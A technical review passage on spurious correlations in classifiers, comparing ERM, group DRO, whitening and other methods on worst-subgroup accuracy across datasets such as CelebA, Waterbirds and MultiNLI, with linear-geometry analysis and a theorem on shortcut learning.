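The comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues also includes GRACE, an international registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, used here to predict death in hospital. ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy was 93.3%. Without subgroup labels, thirteen alternatives did worse, including Just Train Twice at 67.2% and three methods at or below 53%. Some of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. Choosing settings with the full subgroup labels raised Just Train Twice to 90.2%, but all eleven existing alternatives in that test still did worse than ERM. MARLA reached 94.2% without labels and 95.0% with them. MARLA's developers ran these comparisons, so they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals.

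On GRACE, ERM's average accuracy was 95.1%, less than two points above its accuracy on the worst subgroup, so there was little gap to close. When the gap is this small, a method that gives extra weight to mistakes may be emphasising mislabelled or unpredictable cases instead of a neglected subgroup.

Even correct subgroup labels do not always help. Sohoni and colleagues also trained networks to recognise malignant skin lesions. Some of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch that makes them easy to classify. On the images without a patch, the AUC was 0.922 with ERM and 0.923 with group DRO. On the difficult cases that had required a biopsy, it was 0.875 with both. These subgroups made up roughly half and a quarter of the benign images, so neither was rare. The lack of improvement is therefore more consistent with inherent hardness than with imbalance.

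## How closely trained classifiers follow the linear analysis

Rarity alone does not determine how well ERM does on a subgroup. In 2020, Sohoni and colleagues trained networks on CelebA, where blond men make up 6% of the blond faces, and worst-subgroup accuracy was 40.3%. For another task, they labelled MNIST handwritten digits as "below 5" or "5 and above" and removed 95% of the eights, so that eights made up only 1.2% of their label. Worst-subgroup accuracy was nevertheless 93.9%, so the network got at least that share of the eights right.

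The number of examples doesn't explain this either. CelebA has 1,387 blond men to train on, whereas the modified digit set has about 300 eights.

### Blond men and eights

Hair colour being harder to judge than a digit explains little of the gap between the two datasets. Group DRO with the true subgroup labels reached 89.3% on CelebA and 96.8% on the digits, so ERM fell 49 points short of an attainable accuracy on CelebA and 3 points short on the digits.

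The labels are also less balanced in CelebA, where only 15% of the faces are blond. ERM sets its threshold to favour the more common label, which lowers accuracy on blond women as well as blond men. But ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy was only 30.6% even on a version with equal numbers of blond and non-blond faces, which Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) used in *HSFM*.

Geometry is the most likely remaining cause. In the full CelebA training set, 98% of the men and 76% of the women are not blond, so features that indicate a man count as evidence against blond hair. This evidence is wrong for every blond man, just as x₁ is wrong for the rare subgroup in the two-dimensional example. The digit task has no obvious feature of this kind. Some eights look like threes, but the strokes that identify a five or a seven need not count against an eight.

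Coloured digits are a closer comparison because the images and the two labels are the same and only the shortcut is new. Park and colleagues report results for ColorMNIST with a colour that agrees with the label in 80% of the training images. The rare subgroups therefore make up 20% of the data, many times the share of the eights, yet ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy was 30.9%. Group DRO reached only 73.1%, so the task itself is harder, but ERM still scored more than 40 points below Group DRO.

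The kind of shortcut also matters. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared shortcuts of different complexity. When the shortcut was simple, such as background brightness or a visible watermark, ERM networks relied on it almost exclusively, and their accuracy on the rare subgroups dropped steeply.

### Current pretrained image models

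Yazdan Parast and colleagues trained several pretrained image models with ERM. They trained every layer of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. For CLIP, a larger model pretrained to match images with captions, they trained only a linear layer on its fixed features. In the Dominoes data, each image shows a car or a truck above a handwritten 0 or 1, and the digit is the spurious feature.

| Data | Rare fraction | Model | Worst-subgroup accuracy | Average accuracy |
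|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | ResNet-50 | 74.6% | 90.2% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | ConvNeXt | 82.7% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | CLIP, linear layer only | 68.4% | 89.4% |
| Dominoes | 10% | ResNet-50 | 78.6% | 88.8% |
| CelebA, equal labels | 6% of blond faces | ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 95.8% |
| CelebA subset | 2% of each label | CLIP, linear layer only | 50.0% | 74.5% |

ResNet-50 did 44 points worse on CelebA than on Waterbirds, although the rare subgroup made up almost the same fraction of each dataset. The size of the pretrained model made less difference than the data. The linear layer on CLIP did worse on Waterbirds than the fully trained ResNet-50.

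Published ERM figures for CelebA vary a great deal even though the share of blond men hardly changes. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* gives 47.2% when subgroup labels guide the choice of settings and 54.3% when they do not, and Park and colleagues repeat a figure of 62.6% from an earlier comparison. The test set has only 180 blond men, so each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, which is much too small to explain a range from 30.6% to 62.6%. Details of training can evidently move accuracy from below chance to above it.

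### A linear layer at chance

The linear analysis applies most directly to the CLIP results, because the features, a and b all stayed fixed. For the CelebA subset, Yazdan Parast and colleagues made men rare among blond faces and women rare among non-blond faces. Each label had 5,000 training examples from its common subgroup and 100 from its rare one, and the test set had 100 images from each of the four subgroups.

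An average of 74.5% means 298 correct answers out of 400 on that test set. The worst subgroup had 50 of them, which leaves 248 for the other three. If the classifier got about 99% of each dominant subgroup right, it got about 50% of the other rare subgroup right as well. Both rare centres would then lie close to the decision boundary. That would mean either that a and b are nearly perpendicular in CLIP's features, or that a rare fraction of 2% happens to be close to the critical fraction.

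A formula from Stromberg and colleagues shows what else these two accuracies imply. They worked out the accuracy of a linear layer trained with squared loss when every subgroup has the same covariance. Let D be the distance between the two labels' centres when the spurious attribute is the same, and C the distance between the two subgroups of one label, both measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the two directions do not interact, then

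rare accuracy = Φ((D² − fC²)/(2√(D² + f²C²))), with f = (1 − 2α)/(1 + α(1 − α)C²).

The factor f measures how much the classifier uses the spurious direction. It falls from 1 to 0 as the rare fraction α rises from 0 to one half. As α approaches 0, the sign depends on D² − C², which is the earlier rule about the shared and differing parts of a and b. (Stromberg and colleagues print the denominator as 2(D + fC), but under their own assumptions the two lengths combine as in a right-angled triangle. The sign is the same either way.)

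An accuracy of 99% on the dominant subgroup and 50% on the rare one at α = 2% requires D to be about 3.1 and C about 3.5. With these values, the formula gives the rest of the curve.

| Rare fraction α | Projected rare accuracy |
|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 38% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 87% |
| 50% | 94% |

Accuracy changes gradually along this curve, rising from 50% to 87% as the rare fraction grows tenfold, from 2% to 20%. In the 2020 example with s = 0.25, a threefold increase in the rare fraction raised accuracy from 10% to 90%. The change is more gradual here because the clouds in CLIP's features are wide compared with the distances between them, so a small rotation of the boundary changes the predictions for only a few examples. A sharp threshold therefore requires narrow clouds as well as an obtuse angle between a and b.

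The projection extends a single measured point, which is uncertain by about ten percentage points because it comes from 100 test images. It also looks too favourable at the balanced end. Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method, which retrains the linear layer to do better on difficult examples, reached 81.0% on the worst subgroup, below the projected 94%. Real subgroups probably differ in shape as well as in position.

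### Experiments that change the rare fraction

Bissoto and colleagues varied the rare subgroup's share in a chest X-ray task, recognising an enlarged heart. They added an artificial hospital tag to a fraction p of the images with the condition and to a fraction 1 − p of those without it, so the rare subgroup, where tag and diagnosis disagreed, made up 1 − p of the images. They added a second artefact, bright vertical lines, independently by the same rule. They trained a ResNet-50 on about 179,000 images at p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and tested it on images where neither artefact was related to the diagnosis. The accuracy gap between subgroups grew as p rose.

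The direction of the effect agrees with the linear analysis, but the experiment covers only rare fractions of 40%, 30% and 20%. In the linear example with R = 1 and in the projection above, accuracy changes fastest at much smaller fractions. Wang and Wang's Waterbirds results, described earlier, come closer to testing the shape of the accuracy curve, but their classifier did not minimise the logistic loss.

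Changing the rare subgroup's share of the training data can also affect accuracy for reasons other than a turned boundary. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a strong pretrained model that learns from labels produced by a weaker one. Its theory uses linear layers on fixed features and lets the rare subgroup make up different fractions of the two models' training data. When the fractions are equal and there is enough data, the strong model always improves on the weak one. As the squared difference between the fractions grows, the improvement tends to shrink and can disappear.

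That dependence is smooth because, in their set-up, the feature that determines the outcome has the same distribution and the same effect in both groups. The groups' shares affect only how accurately each model estimates that effect. Their result does not bear on the critical fraction, because no rare group's centre is on the wrong side of a boundary.

### Experiments that change the penalty

In the linear example, a stronger penalty raises the critical fraction and so lowers accuracy on a rare subgroup. Sagawa and colleagues varied the strength of the L2 penalty on CelebA, Waterbirds and their synthetic data. At every model size, ERM's worst-subgroup error was similar or higher with a strong penalty than with a weak one or none.

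This result fits the predicted direction but only weakly supports a threshold. ERM did badly on the rare subgroup at every penalty strength. Weakening the penalty fixes this in two dimensions but did not here, probably because of memorisation.

The evidence on stopping time is similarly mixed. Sohoni and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which stage of an ERM training run to keep. On Waterbirds, choosing by overall validation accuracy gave a worst-subgroup accuracy of 60.7% or 63.3%, depending on how they weighted the subgroups, and choosing by worst-subgroup accuracy gave 68.8%. Stopping time therefore affects worst-subgroup accuracy. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports cases where longer ERM training lowered it, unlike in the noiseless 2020 example.

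A penalty on the learned features can have the opposite effect to a penalty on the weights. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy on CelebA was 44.8% with ordinary weight decay and 52.6% with a penalty on the size of the last-layer features. On Waterbirds the figures were 78.9% and 79.8%. As the feature penalty grew on CelebA, accuracy on the blond subgroups rose and eventually passed the average.

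Shrinking every feature by the same factor would have the same effect as lowering R, which hurts the rare subgroup, so the gain must come from something else. The penalty may have shrunk some features more than others and so changed the angle between a and b. But accuracy rose for blond women as well as blond men, so the network may just have become more likely to predict the rare label.

### Changing the geometry of a linear layer

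An L2 penalty treats all directions in feature space alike, but the data vary more in some directions than in others. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) used whitening to change the geometry of a logistic regression without changing the examples or their shares. Whitening centres the features, removes the correlations between them and rescales them so that the variance is 1 in every direction.

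Let v_j be the weight on direction j after whitening, and let V_j be the variance of the original data in that direction. Holstege and colleagues show that the penalty on the original weights equals

τ · Σ v_j²/V_j,

where τ is the penalty's strength. A direction with high variance is therefore cheap to use. If the spurious feature varies more than the core one, the penalty favours it even before the rare fraction comes in. After whitening, the penalty is τ · Σ v_j², and no direction is cheaper than another.

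Without noise, whitening completely solves the 2020 example. After whitening, the sum Σ v_j² equals the average squared score, so each example with score t contributes log(1 + exp(−t)) + τt² to the objective. This is smallest at the same t for every example. A vector w along (−1, 4) gives both subgroups exactly that score, so the rare fraction and the strength of the penalty no longer affect the direction. With noise, whitening helps only up to a point, because a sufficiently rare subgroup is again misclassified.

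Holstege and colleagues also prove a result for data with more noise features than examples, the setting in which memorisation hurts the rare subgroup. In their simulated example, the rare fraction is 10% and the spurious feature is five times as large as the core one. After whitening, their limiting formula does not depend on the size of the spurious feature, and it gives average contributions to the score of 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one.

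Holstege and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to the last-layer features of trained networks. On Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, whitening raised worst-subgroup accuracy by 13.5 points. Scaling each feature to variance 1 without removing correlations left accuracy 23.6 points lower than whitening did. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA. Each comparison used the same rare examples and the same network, so these gains cannot come from a change in the rare subgroup's share. They may not come from geometry alone, however, because the researchers chose the penalty separately for each version of the features, from a grid of 24 values.

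### Logistic regression on a language model's activations

In MultiNLI, a classifier labels a pair of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature. They appear in 16% of the contradictions in the training set and in only 2% to 3% of the examples with each of the other two labels.

Holstege and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the final-layer activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. Whitening the activations did not significantly change worst-subgroup accuracy. The resulting classifier relied on lower-variance directions, but negation may not be a high-variance feature in BERT, and it can be real evidence about what a sentence implies. Worst-subgroup accuracy was much higher with DeBERTa-v3, a later language model, whatever the preprocessing, and its better features helped more than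 any change to the linear layer.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* reports a worst-subgroup accuracy of 67.9% for ERM on MultiNLI, against an average of 82.4%. On CivilComments, where the task is to recognise toxic comments and the spurious feature is a mention of a minority group, the worst-subgroup accuracy is 69.5%. The rare subgroups in MultiNLI are less than half as common within their labels as blond men are within theirs, yet ERM classifies them considerably more accurately. A possible geometric reason is that most contradictions contain no negation, so negation contributes little to the average contradiction, whereas 94% of the blond faces are women.

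In these experiments the logistic regression stands in for a network's last layer. Researchers also use such models as linear probes, to test whether a language model's activations contain some piece of information. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who trains a logistic regression to detect gender information. On sentences with explicit evidence, such as "She is a doctor", the probe separates the two classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The paper argues that a probe's performance depends jointly on the geometry of the activations, the sample size and the fraction of inputs that carry any demographic evidence.

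The last effect can be large. Suppose 10% of the inputs in each class carry unmistakable evidence of their class and the other 90% carry none. If we draw one input at random from each class, there is a 19% chance that at least one is informative. Even if the probe ranks all of those pairs correctly, its overall AUC is only 0.595, because it can only guess on the rest. An auditor who saw that figure might conclude that the activations hold almost no gender information, although the probe is never wrong on the informative inputs. This is the reverse of the chest-drain case, where a good average hid poor performance on a subgroup.

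Sharing a probe between groups brings back the original problem. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) used ridge regression on a language model's activations to predict how demographic groups answer opinion questions. In a pilot that used a single probe for all the groups, the 23 groups with plenty of data dominated the one with little.

### When the features change during training

In a network, a and b are averages of learned features, so they change as the network trains. The linear analysis can still describe the last layer at any moment. On CelebA with equal labels, ERM's worst-subgroup accuracy was 30.6%. Yazdan Parast and colleagues list 88.3% for a method that retrains only the last layer on validation data with balanced subgroups. The learned features therefore allowed a good boundary, but ERM produced a bad one, as in the two-dimensional example.

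Those features also seem to form early. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* retrained the last layer in the same way at different stages of ERM training. On every dataset, five passes over the data were enough for nearly the best result, and further training generally made little difference.

Linear theory cannot explain why a network learns one feature before another, but LaBonte and Muthukumar explain it in the proof of their theorem on shortcuts. The theorem uses a task called exclusive-or (XOR). Each of the d inputs is +1 or −1, and the label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they match. The shortcut x₃ disagrees with the label in a fraction α of the examples, and the remaining inputs are random.

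Taken separately, x₁ and x₂ have no average relation to the label. On the raw inputs, the label-signed means are therefore a = (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) and b = (0, 0, −1, 0, ...), which point in exactly opposite directions. No linear classifier on these inputs does well on both subgroups. A network has to build an XOR feature first. If that feature has strength u and the shortcut has strength v, the means become (u, v) and (u, −v), and

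a·b = u² − v².

Training thus changes the angle between a and b, and the outcome depends on which strength grows faster.

LaBonte and Muthukumar show that their network learns the shortcut, x₃, before the XOR feature. Each hidden unit in the network outputs zero when its weighted input is negative. Very early in training, each unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as that unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the weight on x₃ grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR inputs lack this early growth because those inputs are informative only in combination.

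After that, as in the linear case, the dominant examples have high scores and small slopes, so they barely influence training. They would otherwise have strengthened the XOR feature, which is also correct for them. The shortcut continues to grow, but more slowly, and the XOR feature stays weak. After a number of steps proportional to log d divided by the learning rate, up to a smaller factor in one version of the theorem, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the dominant subgroup and at most d^(−C) on the rare one, for some constant C > 0. As d grows, these bounds approach 100% and 0%.

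The theorem requires small initial weights, a small learning rate, enough hidden units and batches considerably larger than d. Every batch consists of new examples, so the network cannot memorise the rare ones, and it fails for a different reason than overparameterised linear models do. In one version of the theorem, the network also trains on about as many examples in total as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR when there is no shortcut.

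The most restrictive condition is that α must shrink faster than 1/log d, and a rough calculation suggests why. The number of steps times the learning rate is about log d over the whole run, so the rare examples can increase the logarithm of the XOR feature's strength by an amount of order α log d. Unless that product goes to zero, they might restore the feature's strength before training ends. Only the later phase needs this condition, since the shortcut's early exponential growth also occurs when α is constant.

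For a constant α, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR.
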